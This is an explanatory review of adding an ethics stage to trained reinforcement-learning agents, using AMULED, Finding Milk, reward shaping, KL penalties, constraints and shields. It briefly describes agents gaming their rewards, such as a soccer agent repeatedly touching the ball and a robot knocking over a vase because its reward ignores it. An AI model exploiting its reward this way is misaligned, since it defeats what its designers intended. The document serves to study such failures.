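# Ethical fine-tuning of reinforcement-learning agents with a reusable ethical layer

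## What an added ethics stage is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings higher rewards. An ethics stage is a further round of this training that starts once the agent has learned its task. It is meant to change the agent's ethical conduct, for example to stop it from hurting bystanders on the way to its goal. The training signal comes from an ethical layer, a component that rates how ethically acceptable actions are and that its designers hope to reuse across tasks.

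Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, built a system of this kind called AMULED. They trained agents on two toy tasks and then fine-tuned them, which means they continued the training with a new reward. The judgements behind that reward come from people in the method they adapted, but AMULED gets them from a large language model, a program that has learned to write text by training on a vast amount of it.

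### The learning loop and what the reward leaves out

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic loop with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy gives each available action a probability in each state, and in most current systems a neural network computes those probabilities. An untrained thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. After many rounds, it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, because those actions earned reward.

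Formally, training looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Everything the designer wants has to pass through $r$. The thermostat's reward has no term for the electricity bill, so a wasteful policy scores exactly as well as a frugal one if both keep the room warm.

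In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues illustrated the general problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. They wrote that such a reward may "implicitly express indifference" to whatever it omits, and the agent may then cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and it may not be feasible to list every possible kind of damage in advance.

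Finding Milk is a grid version of the same problem. In the version Dubey and colleagues used, a robot starts at (0,0) on an 8-by-8 grid and moves up, down, left or right to reach milk at (7,7). Five cells contain crying babies and six contain sleeping ones. Entering a baby's cell soothes it if it is crying and wakes it if it is asleep. A considerate robot would pass through the crying babies' cells and avoid the sleeping babies' cells, but the task reward depends only on how quickly it reaches the milk.

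The robot's input consists of eight numbers: its own coordinates and those of the milk, the nearest crying baby and the nearest sleeping baby. It ignores the babies even though it has these positions, because the task reward gives it no incentive to use them. Every shortest route takes 14 moves, seven right and seven up in some order, and all 3,432 such routes earn the same reward.

Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, devised the task on a larger grid, with 20 points for reaching the milk and a loss of 1 for each move before that. On the 8 by 8 grid, those figures would give 7 points for a shortest route and 5 for a route two moves longer, before discounting, however many babies wake up. This reward does not favour quieter routes among those of equal length, and it discourages detours. The agents that Dubey and colleagues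 trained on the task alone consistently learned the fastest way to the milk and disregarded the babies.

Driving and Rescuing, the other task, also comes from Wu and Lin. The agent drives for 300 time steps on a five-lane road, faster than the traffic around it, and at each step it steers left, steers right or goes straight. Its input is the distance to the nearest car and to the nearest stranded grandmother in its own lane and in the lanes on either side. Its primary goal is to avoid collisions. It should also change lanes rarely and rescue as many grandmothers as possible, which in this simplified world means driving through their positions. The goals conflict because a rescue can require swerving towards another car, whereas in Finding Milk a single shortest route can sometimes serve the task and all the babies.

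### Adding to the reward, and learning it from people

The direct remedy is to make the reward depend on the babies. Reward shaping does this by adding a term $F$ to the task reward, so the agent learns from $r' = r + F$. For Finding Milk, Dubey and colleagues wrote one such term by hand as a comparison. It adds 1 for each crying baby the robot passes through and subtracts 1 for each sleeping one.

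The usual purpose of reward shaping is to speed up learning, and in that role it ought to leave the best policy alone. It does not always do so. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. A proof in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* establishes when an added reward is safe in this respect. It must have the form

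$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state the agent enters, $s$ is the state it leaves, and $\Phi$, the potential, is any function that attaches a number to each state. Suppose the cell of a sleeping baby has potential −1 and every other cell has 0. Leaving the discount aside, the robot loses a point on entering the cell and gets it back on leaving, so over the whole route the penalty vanishes.

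Later shaping rewards must not cancel an ethical penalty. Shaping for ethics is meant to change which policy is best, so it gives up the guarantee that the best policy will stay the same. A badly chosen term can spoil the task or lead the agent to exploit the added reward, like the footballer that kept tapping the ball.

Writing the term by hand also brings back the problem of having to list everything the agent should consider. Wu and Lin imagined a supermarket robot whose designers would have to think of elderly shoppers, lost children and wet floors as well as the shopping itself. Learning from human feedback replaces the list with people's judgements, which are used to train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an action or a course of action. Lambert recounts that in TAMER, an early system, people scored an agent's actions and the system learned a reward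 model from the scores. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues had people compare stretches of play by agents in Atari video games, and trained a reward model on the comparisons. Once trained, a reward model can supply the reward at every step without a person watching.

Developers of chatbots took up the procedure, and with it came the problem of preserving what a system can already do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a random policy, whereas a chatbot's developers start from a model that already writes well. The common safeguard is a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the tuned policy's action probabilities move away from those of the base policy, the policy as it stood before the tuning. Training then maximises the expected value of

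$$r_\theta(s,a) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the reward model's rating, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies give identical probabilities. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new policy closer to its starting point, which limits how far it can change to increase reward.

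The analogy between chatbots and robots is limited because chatbot training usually treats a whole reply as one action with one score, while a robot on a grid makes fourteen or more moves, each of which changes the situation it faces next.

### The parts of the method and the two places where the layer acts

In Finding Milk, the base policy heads for the milk and ignores the babies. The ethics stage also needs feedback on what the robot should do from a given position. Human feedback comes from people, as comparisons, labels, reasons or records of what they did, while stand-in feedback comes from a language model or a programmed rule. The ethical layer turns the feedback into a numerical ethical score for each action in a situation. In AMULED, the language model answers from the standpoint of five families of moral theory, and a formula merges the answers into one score per move. Fine-tuning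 then trains a copy of the base policy on those scores, with a KL penalty. AMULED drops the original task reward, but the penalty still keeps the robot near its old route to the milk. The scores can also favor moving toward the milk, because the prompt gives the language model the task of finding the milk as quickly as possible and tells it to consider the distance to the milk as well as the babies.

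AMULED's layer acts on the reward during training. The tuning alters the policy network itself, and afterwards the robot can run without the layer. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, applied their scorer at the moment of choice instead. Their agents play text-based games, have already learned to collect points, and undergo no further training. Classifiers estimate whether each available action involves, for example, killing, stealing or deception, and the system mixes the resulting probabilities with the agent's own:

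$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{scorer}}(a)$$

Suppose a sleeping baby lies to the milk robot's right, and the robot's base policy gives "up" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each. If the scorer gives 0.9 to "up" and 0.1 to "right", and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the robot goes up with probability 0.7. Strictly speaking, this setup has an ethical layer but no ethics stage.

Mixing lets an operator adjust $\alpha$ without retraining, but it requires running the scorer at every move. It also seems less effective at guiding the robot towards distant goals. A training reward for soothing a baby five cells away raises the value of the moves that lead there, while mixing influences only the robot's next move, unless the scorer itself accounts for later moves.

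Most research has focused on changing the reward function. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a survey of the field, lists 22 papers that do this and eight that modify the policy, with three papers in both groups.

### From ethics shaping to AMULED

The idea of a separate, reusable component goes back at least to 2016, when Amodei and colleagues suggested, as a direction for research, giving the part of an agent that avoids side effects its own parameters and training it separately. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture, so that part might transfer from one robot to the other.

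Wu and Lin's ethics shaping, from December 2017, rewarded an agent during its initial training for acting as people ordinarily would, although programmed rules generated the "human" behaviour in their experiments. Dubey and colleagues, who first posted their paper in February 2025 and revised it that October, reused two of Wu and Lin's tasks, moved the ethical training into a separate stage, and replaced human judges with a language model. Their comparison agent with "human" feedback also learned from synthetic data, so neither study trained an agent on real people's judgements or recorded actions. Reusing the tasks is still a strength of the later study, because Vishwanath and colleagues found very few test settings that more than one team had used.

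Two papers from August 2026 show how much designs still differ. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) describes a much simpler layer for the game Craftax, a detector that subtracts 10 from the reward whenever the agent commits a specified violation, such as killing a passive creature. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) returns to human feedback, training a policy for autonomous vehicles on pairs of options ranked by people.

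### What "task-agnostic" can mean

Dubey and colleagues call their ethical layer task-agnostic and write that AMULED "demonstrates strong generalization across diverse tasks". Generalization here could mean any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the same recipe works on a new task. A team trains a base policy, obtains feedback, fine-tunes the policy, and ends up with a better-behaved agent. Successful runs on several tasks would support this claim, provided the team reports what it had to change each time. The Craftax layer is a clear example of a repeated recipe, since the penalty stays at 10 but each dilemma has its own definition of a violation.

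A stronger claim is that the same scorer gives sound scores on a task that was not used to build it. Mujtaba and colleagues trained their classifiers on one set of games and used them on others. The agents were tested on the same games they had trained on, so only the classifiers were used on unfamiliar games. To support a claim of this kind of reuse, researchers must apply the unchanged scorer to a held-out task and check its scores against judgements from another source.

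The most ambitious claim is that the tuned agent itself behaves better on tasks it never saw, with no more tuning. For example, a robot that had learned to avoid sleeping babies would also step around a sleeping dog in a different building. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) argue in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* that moral learning has to generalise across environments because moral preferences are general and should apply in any situation an agent meets. To show that the tuned agent generalises, the researchers would need an out-of-distribution test, in which they freeze its policy and compare it with the base policy in situations that differ in kind from those used in training.

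AMULED's experiments mainly test whether the recipe can be reused, since the researchers carried it out on two tasks. They kept the language model, the five moral standpoints and the merging formula the same for both, which is some evidence that the scorer is reusable. But they also wrote a new description of each task for the language model, and in the one for Finding Milk they stated explicitly that entering a sleeping baby's cell will wake the baby. They did not test whether a trained agent could transfer between tasks. The milk-finding policy takes eight numbers and chooses among four moves, while the driving policy takes six and chooses among three, so neither network could run on the other's task without being rebuilt.

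## Choosing between a separate stage and ethics built into the first training

A designer can teach the milk robot to respect the babies while it learns to fetch milk, by including ethical rewards from the first episode. These rewards can be written by hand or derived from data. The designer can also treat the task and the ethics as two objectives and calculate how much weight the ethics needs, set a limit on violations, or block forbidden actions as the agent runs. Little research directly helps designers choose between these methods and a separate ethics stage. Vishwanath and colleagues found that teams generally compared their ethical agents with agents that had no ethics at all, and seldom with agents made ethical in another way.

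### Ethical rewards during the first training

Hand-written rewards may be enough where a designer can list everything that matters, but setting the size of those rewards is harder. In Wu and Lin's version of the milk task, the robot loses 1 point for each extra move, so a two-move detour around one sleeping baby raises its score only if the penalty for waking the baby is more than 2 points. In the driving task, the designer has to decide how many collisions one rescue is worth.

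Wu and Lin added that right conduct depends on circumstances, so rewards fixed in advance can go out of date. Their method, ethics shaping, instead learns from records of human behaviour. Earlier methods of learning from demonstrations needed records of people doing the agent's own task, preferably well, and these are expensive to collect. For a supermarket robot, Wu and Lin would accept records of people walking through any shopping district, because they assume that most people behave ethically whatever their goals.

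Each record pairs a situation with the action a person took in it, and counts as one vote for that action. Since the records contain only votes in favour, Wu and Lin subtract the average number of votes per action in that situation. The result, $\Delta_{s,a}$, is positive for popular actions and negative for unpopular ones. The human policy is then

$$\Pr\nolimits_H(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta_{s,a}}$$

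where $C$ expresses how far the designer trusts the votes. Wu and Lin's own formula is longer, but it reduces to this one because the adjusted votes in any situation sum to zero. They set $C$ to 0.95, so an action's weight grows 19-fold with each extra point of $\Delta_{s,a}$.

Suppose that in one cell three people went up, one went right, and nobody went down or left. The adjusted votes are 2, 0, −1 and −1, and the human policy gives "up" a probability of 99.7% and "right" about 0.3%, although a quarter of them went right. The formula exaggerates the majority because its derivation assumes that each situation has exactly one correct action and treats the votes as evidence of which action that is.

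During training, the agent's own policy $\Pr_Q$ comes from its running estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Wu and Lin compare it with the human policy and add this shaping reward:

$$H(s,a)=\begin{cases}-c_n\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\Pr_Q\|\Pr_H) & \text{if } \Pr_Q(a\mid s)>\Pr_H(a\mid s) \text{ and } \Pr_H(a\mid s)<\tau_n\\[2pt] +c_p\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\Pr_Q\|\Pr_H) & \text{if } \Pr_Q(a\mid s)<\Pr_H(a\mid s) \text{ and } \Pr_H(a\mid s)>\tau_p\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

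The top line covers negative ethical decisions, which are actions the agent takes but people almost never do, such as hurting someone. It applies when the agent is more likely than people to choose the action and the human probability is below $\tau_n$, a threshold close to zero. The middle line covers positive ethical decisions, which people nearly always make but the agent neglects, such as stopping for an injured person. For these, the human probability must exceed a high threshold, $\tau_p$. The constants $c_n$ and $c_p$ set the strength of the penalty and the bonus. The divergence is the same as in the KL penalty, but here it pulls the agent's policy towards the human one, and the pull weakens as the two policies converge.

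The thresholds measure only how common an action is. In the example above, "right" would fall below a $\tau_n$ of 0.01 and draw a penalty even if the one person who went that way was heading for a different door. Wu and Lin's safeguard is to collect records from people with many different aims, so that individual habits should cancel out and leave the behavior they share.

Their experiments were certain to meet that condition because a program generated all the "people". In Grab a Milk, the original version of Finding Milk, the robot crosses a 10-by-10 room that holds 16 babies, five of them crying. The simulated people wander at random but follow two rules, each with probability 0.95: they do not walk over a quiet baby, and they go to a crying one in a neighbouring cell. As training went on, the shaped agent got better at both avoiding quiet babies and helping crying ones, and the extra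 goals hardly slowed it in learning the route. It also helped more babies than the simulated people did.

Wu and Lin attribute this to the way reinforcement learning passes reward back from later steps to earlier ones. The agent can learn to head for a crying baby from several cells away, while the simulated people react only to babies next to them. This usefully shows that planning can extend a purely local rule, but it is weak evidence that an agent can surpass human conduct, since the simulated people were random walkers. The agent's state also consists only of its own coordinates, so it learned which cells of one room to enter, and that knowledge would be useless if the babies moved.

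Two driving tasks gave similar results. In Driving and Avoiding, the car had to dodge injured cats, and shaping significantly reduced the number of cats it hit, with no significant change in collisions or task reward. In Driving and Rescuing, the shaped agent rescued significantly more people and collided about as often as the unshaped one, but earned slightly less task reward because rescues require lane changes. For every task, Wu and Lin reported the best results over a range of settings, including $c_n$ and $c_p$, so they still had to tune how much the ethics counted.

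### Calculating how much the ethics must weigh

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, replaced that search with a calculation. They also distrust records of behaviour, because an agent that copies people picks up human habits, which may not be ethical, and because some norms allow no exceptions. For example, a robot sent to buy something should never steal it. In their method, the designer states the moral value explicitly as a set of norms and a rating of how praiseworthy actions are. The rating covers good deeds that no norm requires.

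Their example is a pedestrian who finds rubbish blocking the way. The agent can throw it aside, which may hit another pedestrian, or carry it to a bin and arrive later. The task reward $R_0$ is 20 at the destination and −1 at every other step. The ethical reward $R_v$ is −1 for hitting the other pedestrian and +1 for using the bin. The agent learns from the weighted sum $R_0 + w\,R_v$, and three policies are each the best one for some range of $w$:

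| Policy | Expected task value | Expected ethical value | Best when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Takes care not to hit anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Carries the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The most ethical policy beats the runner-up when the weight $w$ satisfies $0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w$, which requires $w$ to be above 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose 7.1 and trained an ordinary learning agent, which settled on using the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

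They proved that such a weight exists for any finite environment in which the agent can behave ethically. Every optimal policy under the weighted reward then obeys all the norms, acts as praiseworthily as possible, and does as well on the task as those demands allow. The proof takes the designer's statement of the moral value as given and excludes true dilemmas, in which norms contradict each other.

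The guarantee also applies only to the optimal policy. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) restates the result and adds the condition that the agent must approximate the optimal policy well enough. This condition is demanding in the rubbish example, because at a weight of 7.1 the bin policy is worth 2.294 and the runner-up 2.282. A learner that stops slightly short of the optimum could end up with the less ethical policy. A weight of 10 would keep the guarantee and widen the gap to 0.36.

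The calculation also has a drawback, because someone must work out the best policies for every possible weighting before the agent starts to learn. This is feasible on a small grid whose rules the designer knows, but much harder on a busy road. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, applied the approach beyond grids, to a program that conducts surveys inside a game. The program learned to question a simulated player respectfully while gathering as much information as it could.

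### Limits, rankings and shields

A weight puts a price on violations, and an agent that gains enough from its task will pay it. With a constraint, the designer sets a limit instead. Training then maximises the task reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t)\Big] \le d$$

where $c$ is the cost of a violation and $d$ is the amount the designer will tolerate. The usual technique, the Lagrangian method, trains the agent on $r - \lambda c$ and adjusts $\lambda$ along the way, raising it while violations exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below. The limit holds only on average. A robot that may wake one baby per trip on average can wake none on four trips and five on the fifth.

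Another option is to rank the objectives. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a design by Neufeld in which the agent estimates two things for each action, the reward it will bring and the number of norm violations it will lead to. The agent narrows its choice to the actions with the fewest estimated violations, then picks the one with the highest estimated reward. Experts write the norms into a knowledge base. If it contains the rules that fences should be white and that red is not white, the program can infer that a red fence is a violation. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a logical reasoner of this kind during training and turns each violation it detects into a punishment in a second reward.

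A shield blocks forbidden actions while the agent runs, whatever the agent has learned. This is probably the safest choice for a few clear prohibitions, but somebody must state each prohibition exactly, and a program must be able to recognise when it applies. A shield also does little to encourage good deeds. It can keep the robot out of a sleeping baby's cell, but it is an awkward way to get the robot to visit a crying baby. Of the studies that Vishwanath and colleagues classified, 13 used several objectives and only three used constraints or related safety methods.

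### What a separate stage gains and loses

Except for shields, these methods usually act during the first training, so a designer who changes the ethics has to train the agent again. Dubey and colleagues instead tune a copy of the base policy. If the ethical score turns out to be wrong, they can correct it and tune a fresh copy without teaching the robot to find milk again. Since this tuning needs no task reward, it would also suit a designer who has received a trained agent from someone else. And if the scorer does work on several tasks, designers can reuse it instead of building a new one for each.

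Some evidence from robotics suggests that a later training stage can change an agent's behavior without ruining its performance on the task. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) tuned robot policies that had already learned to act on camera images and natural-language instructions. They trained a second network to estimate whether the robot could still stay safe from its current position. The tuning pursued only the task when the robot could stay safe, and only a return to safety when it could not. The finished policy runs without a shield. Across five environments, it cut the total safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA, a Lagrangian method, and raised the task success rate by 0.13. However, both methods are later stages, so the comparison does not show that adding safety later is better than including it in the first training. The feedback came mostly from a vision-language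 model that scored each camera frame. It concerned collisions and similar hazards, which are easier to agree on than ethics.

The main argument against leaving ethics to a separate stage is that the base policy has already formed habits, and the KL penalty discourages changing them. For example, a tuned robot choosing between two moves might need to pick the quieter one with probability 0.9. If the base policy gave that move a probability of 0.5, the KL divergence is about 0.37. If the base policy gave it 0.01, the divergence is about 3.8, ten times as much. In the second case, the robot would also rarely try the quieter move during tuning, so it would have few chances to learn that the move scores better.

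After its first training, a base policy's network may learn less well than a new one would. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that excessive training on an agent's very first interactions can severely impair its later learning, even though the data it collects afterwards are good enough to learn from. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have since moved towards explanations based on measurable changes in the network, such as units that no longer respond to any input. Either explanation could apply to a base policy, but neither source deals with ethical conduct.

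Language models provide the closest evidence on timing, and it is mixed. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), models that received feedback throughout training scored better than models that received it only at the end, usually by a wide margin. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues introduced safety material at the start, after 20% or after 60% of the training text. With ordinary text generation, the later starts often produced the safest models, even though those models had seen less safety material. An immediate start worked best with a generation method that screens out dangerous continuations. All of these schedules introduced the material before the initial training ended. Sam and colleagues describe the usual practice of waiting until afterwards as brittle, because even harmless further training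 can undo the safety training. This suggests that a designer who retrains the milk robot on its task after the ethics stage should repeat that stage.

Fine-tuning can change a trained agent's habits in some cases. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), researchers used preference comparisons to steer a trained video-game agent to the left one of several jump pads. The agent learned to go there consistently, even with a reward model trained on only 100 comparisons, though the tuning took more than a day. Choosing a jump pad is very different from acting ethically, so the result mainly shows that the technique can redirect a trained agent.

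An experiment would settle the matter if it applied the same ethical score to one agent from the start and to another after it had learned the task, with equal total training. Dubey and colleagues' hand-written rewards, which did best on Finding Milk, were part of the first training, but they differed from AMULED's score in content as well as timing. Until someone runs that experiment, the case for a separate stage rests on convenience, which matters a lot when the agent already exists. For an agent that has to practise in the real world, building ethics into the first training seems preferable, because the agent would otherwise do harm while it learned the task.

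### The objection from virtue

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) object to most of these options. They argue that rules and shields fail when situations are ambiguous or norms shift, and that they produce compliance without forming lasting habits. They also argue that rewards often combine several moral considerations into a single number, which hides the trade-offs and encourages the agent to exploit the number. They would instead treat ethics as character, a set of dispositions that persist when incentives, partners or surroundings change. They would test an agent by reversing its incentives or swapping its partners and checking whether its conduct stays the same.

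They offer a research agenda and no experiments of their own. One of their proposals, affinity-based reinforcement learning, bears directly on fine-tuning. It uses a penalty that grows as the agent departs from a virtuous policy chosen in advance by the designer. When an earlier team tested this in a game modelled on *Papers, Please*, a stronger penalty made the agent choose the honest action more often. AMULED's KL penalty works in much the same way, except that it keeps the agent close to a base policy that ignores the babies.

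The complaint about single numbers seems to apply with full force to AMULED's merged score. Yet Ghasemi and Crowley themselves raise the possibility that standard reinforcement learning cannot avoid such a reduction. If so, the shape of the number is what matters, and the best reply comes from their own later work with Prabhjyot Singh, *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*. There the three of them gave the agent a single utility for each whole episode:

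$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R \;-\; \rho\, v$$

$R$ is the task score, $v$ the number of violations, $k$ the number the designer tolerates, and $\rho$ a small penalty for each violation. The function $\sigma$ is almost 1 while $v$ is within the limit $k$ and almost 0 beyond it.

With a limit of one kill and a penalty of 1 per kill, an episode with 35 points and one kill is worth about 34. An episode with 38 points and two kills is worth about −2, because exceeding the limit triggers the switch, which removes the task score. With the same penalty but no switch, the two episodes would be worth 34 and 36, so the one with two kills would score higher.

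In the dilemma that forbids killing harmless creatures, agents trained on this utility killed more than one in 0.4% of episodes, compared with 1.3% for the Lagrangian method and 13.8% for a weighted sum. Their average task scores were similar, at 34.2, 34.3 and 35.3 respectively. Training on a single number can therefore produce a fairly firm limit. The reply is incomplete, because each dilemma involved only one kind of violation and so could not test a conflict between two values. All the agents learned their ethics in the first training, with three runs per setting, and Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley did not test whether the restraint would last if incentives changed. The virtue critique is stronger as advice about measurement, since the designer can still count each kind of violation separately even if training merges the values.

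### Preparing the base policy

A designer who chooses a separate stage needs to freeze the base policy by saving a copy of the network before fine-tuning and leaving that copy unchanged. The frozen copy serves as the reference for the KL penalty and later as the control for evaluating the tuned agent.

The designer then runs the policy over many episodes with learning switched off and records how well it does its task. For the milk robot, the useful figures are the share of trips that reach the milk and the number of moves they take. For the car, they are collisions and lane changes per 300-step drive. These figures show how much the ethical training reduces task performance. In the Craftax dilemma about killing, the agent without ethical training averaged 37 points, while the strictest ethical agents, with near-perfect compliance, averaged between 31 and 32, about 16% lower.

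The same runs provide the count of ethical violations. The detector should be the one later used to evaluate the tuned agent, and it should neither reward the agent nor end the episode. It also has to count every event. Craftax's built-in achievement flags register only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode, so Singh and colleagues counted deaths directly. They checked their counter on one policy that never attacks and another that always does. For the milk robot, woken babies and neglected crying babies need separate counts, because a robot that avoids every baby wakes fewer of them but neglects the ones that are crying. The record should include the average number of violations per episode, the share of episodes with any violation, and the average for the worst tenth of episodes.

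Sometimes the count shows that there is nothing to fix. Another Craftax dilemma forbids attacking enemies that are still far away, and the agent without ethical training attacked them only about once in 70,000 steps. No ethical training could have made a visible difference, and one version lowered the agent's task score by about 1.5 points without making it safer. The designer should then skip ethical training or look for situations in which the agent has an incentive to break the rule.

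## Collecting the human feedback

Recordings of the base policy show where the agent behaves badly, and the designer can also show them to people to collect feedback. Forms of feedback differ in how much effort they require, what they can express and how they can mislead.

### What each kind of feedback can express

Records of behaviour are easy to obtain if someone has already collected them, and Wu and Lin designed their ethics shaping to learn from such records. A record shows what a person did but not whether the person would defend it. Someone who walks past a crying baby may believe that babies should settle by themselves, or may not have heard the crying. Records also contain few rare situations such as imminent collisions, where guidance matters most.

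In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two trips and picks the better one. Most people find this easier than scoring a trip out of ten, and raters do not have to agree on what a seven means. But if one trip wakes three babies and the other wakes four, the rater will pick the first, and that choice will not show that both trips were unacceptable. It also will not show which of the fourteen or more moves led to the choice.

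Labeling single actions fixes both problems, because each label judges one particular action. Mujtaba and colleagues trained their classifiers for text games on labels of this type. But someone has to label many actions, often without seeing what comes next. A rater may reject a step into a sleeping baby's cell even when it is the only way to reach a baby in distress. A plain "unacceptable" label also doesn't distinguish waking a baby from injuring one.

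A correction that includes a reason is the most informative feedback because it specifies what the agent should have done and which fact justified that action. But it takes the rater longer to give, and the designer needs a program that can turn reasons into changes in behaviour.

Stand-in feedback costs very little per judgement, and a language model can rate every move in every situation. Some tasks are small enough for people to do the same. One fixed room of Finding Milk has only 222 possible moves before the robot reaches the milk, if we ignore which babies it has already soothed or woken. Five people who each spent ten seconds on every move would need about three hours in total. The total rises quickly if the babies change places between trips, and Dubey and colleagues reasonably warn that human samples may be too sparse for large tasks.

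### Two raters and 200 collisions

*The Ethical Decision Head* (August 2026) describes one of the few attempts to train an ethical agent on real people's preferences. The agent controls a car that is about to crash and cannot brake in time. The agent receives 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction, and chooses to go straight, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios, each involving a single decision, and used 160 for training and 40 for testing.

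The researchers began with a codebook, a set of rules for constructing scenarios and working out the correct action in each. Under the rule they call utilitarian, the correct action is the one that hits the fewest pedestrians. That action is swerving left in 100 scenarios, going straight in 60 and swerving right in 40. Two graders applied the rules by hand, and the researchers revised the codebook and the scenarios wherever the graders disagreed.

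In a separate exercise, two people from a college population compared pairs of trajectories and chose the more ethically appropriate one in each pair. Neither had studied Kantian or utilitarian ethics. A reward model learned from these preferences. The agent's reward gave the model's output a weight of 0.7 and programmed safety constraints a weight of 0.3.

After two million training steps, the agent chose the casualty-minimising action in 42.5% of the test scenarios. It never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios, although left was the most common correct action. The researchers then removed the reward model and trained an agent directly on the simulated environment's built-in reward. Its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They also trained an agent on a rule they call Kantian, under which going straight is always correct. It learned to go straight every time, which shows that the training code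 worked but doesn't measure moral learning.

The researchers write that the agent favoured self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half of the scenarios, because the raters had rewarded it. They link this to omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. In their view, the agent learned ethics "as humans practice it" rather than failing to learn it.

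The agent's choices fit this explanation poorly. A bias against acting should have discouraged both swerves, but the agent avoided only the left one and still swerved right. Self-sacrifice and inaction are also different tendencies, and an explanation that allows for either can fit almost any departure from the rule. The figure of about half may have a simpler source. Left was correct in exactly half of the scenarios, so an agent that never swerved left got all of those wrong.

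If the test scenarios had the same mix as the full set, left was the correct action in 20 of them. All 17 of the agent's correct answers would then have come from the other 20, a success rate of 85%. An agent that follows the casualty rule fairly well but doesn't use one of its three actions seems more likely to have a training fault than its own moral outlook.

The researchers attribute the growing gap in the training curves between the learned reward and the true objective to "reward model overfitting to human preference noise", which means the model learned chance patterns in its training examples. With only two raters, nobody can tell whether the agent picked up a bias that people share, the quirks of these two individuals, or errors that the reward model introduced. The researchers list the number of raters as a limitation and advise against generalising from the pair.

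The accuracy figures are also less precise than they look. A score of 17 out of 40 has a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 58%. An agent that always swerved left would score 50% on the full set. The 90.3% is a peak on a training curve, not a comparable test score. It cannot come from a single pass through the 40 test scenarios, because 36 correct answers would give 90.0% and 37 would give 92.5%.

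Direct training very probably did work better, given the size of the gap. But removing the reward model took away both the raters' opinions and the network that had learned them, so the comparison cannot show which caused the failure. To find out, the researchers could count how often each rater preferred the option with more casualties, which requires no training. They could also train the reward model on artificial comparisons that follow the casualty rule perfectly. If the agent still never swerved left, the raters' opinions would not be the cause.

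### Corrections that come with a reason

The raters could have made their comparisons clearer by also explaining them. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, published online in July 2025, Lisa Dargasz built an agent that learns from explanations. The agent is a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge over a river. If it bumps into people on the bridge, it may push them off. Other people fall into the water from the shore and may drown unless the robot pulls them out.

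A "moral judge" watches the robot. When the robot violates an obligation, the judge returns a pair $(\varphi, X)$, where $\varphi$ is the obligation and $X$ is the fact that gave rise to it. For example, if the robot continues its delivery while someone is drowning, the judge returns "rescue the person" and "there is a person in the water". The robot stores the rule $X \rightarrow \varphi$ and applies it whenever $X$ holds.

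The robot also learns priorities from the corrections. Suppose it has learned to rescue people and to avoid pushing them, and someone is drowning on the far side while another person stands on the bridge. The robot cannot follow both rules and has not yet ranked them, so it picks one at random. If it picks the rule against pushing and stays off the bridge, the judge returns the duty to rescue and the reason for it. The robot then ranks rescuing above not pushing in every later conflict between the two.

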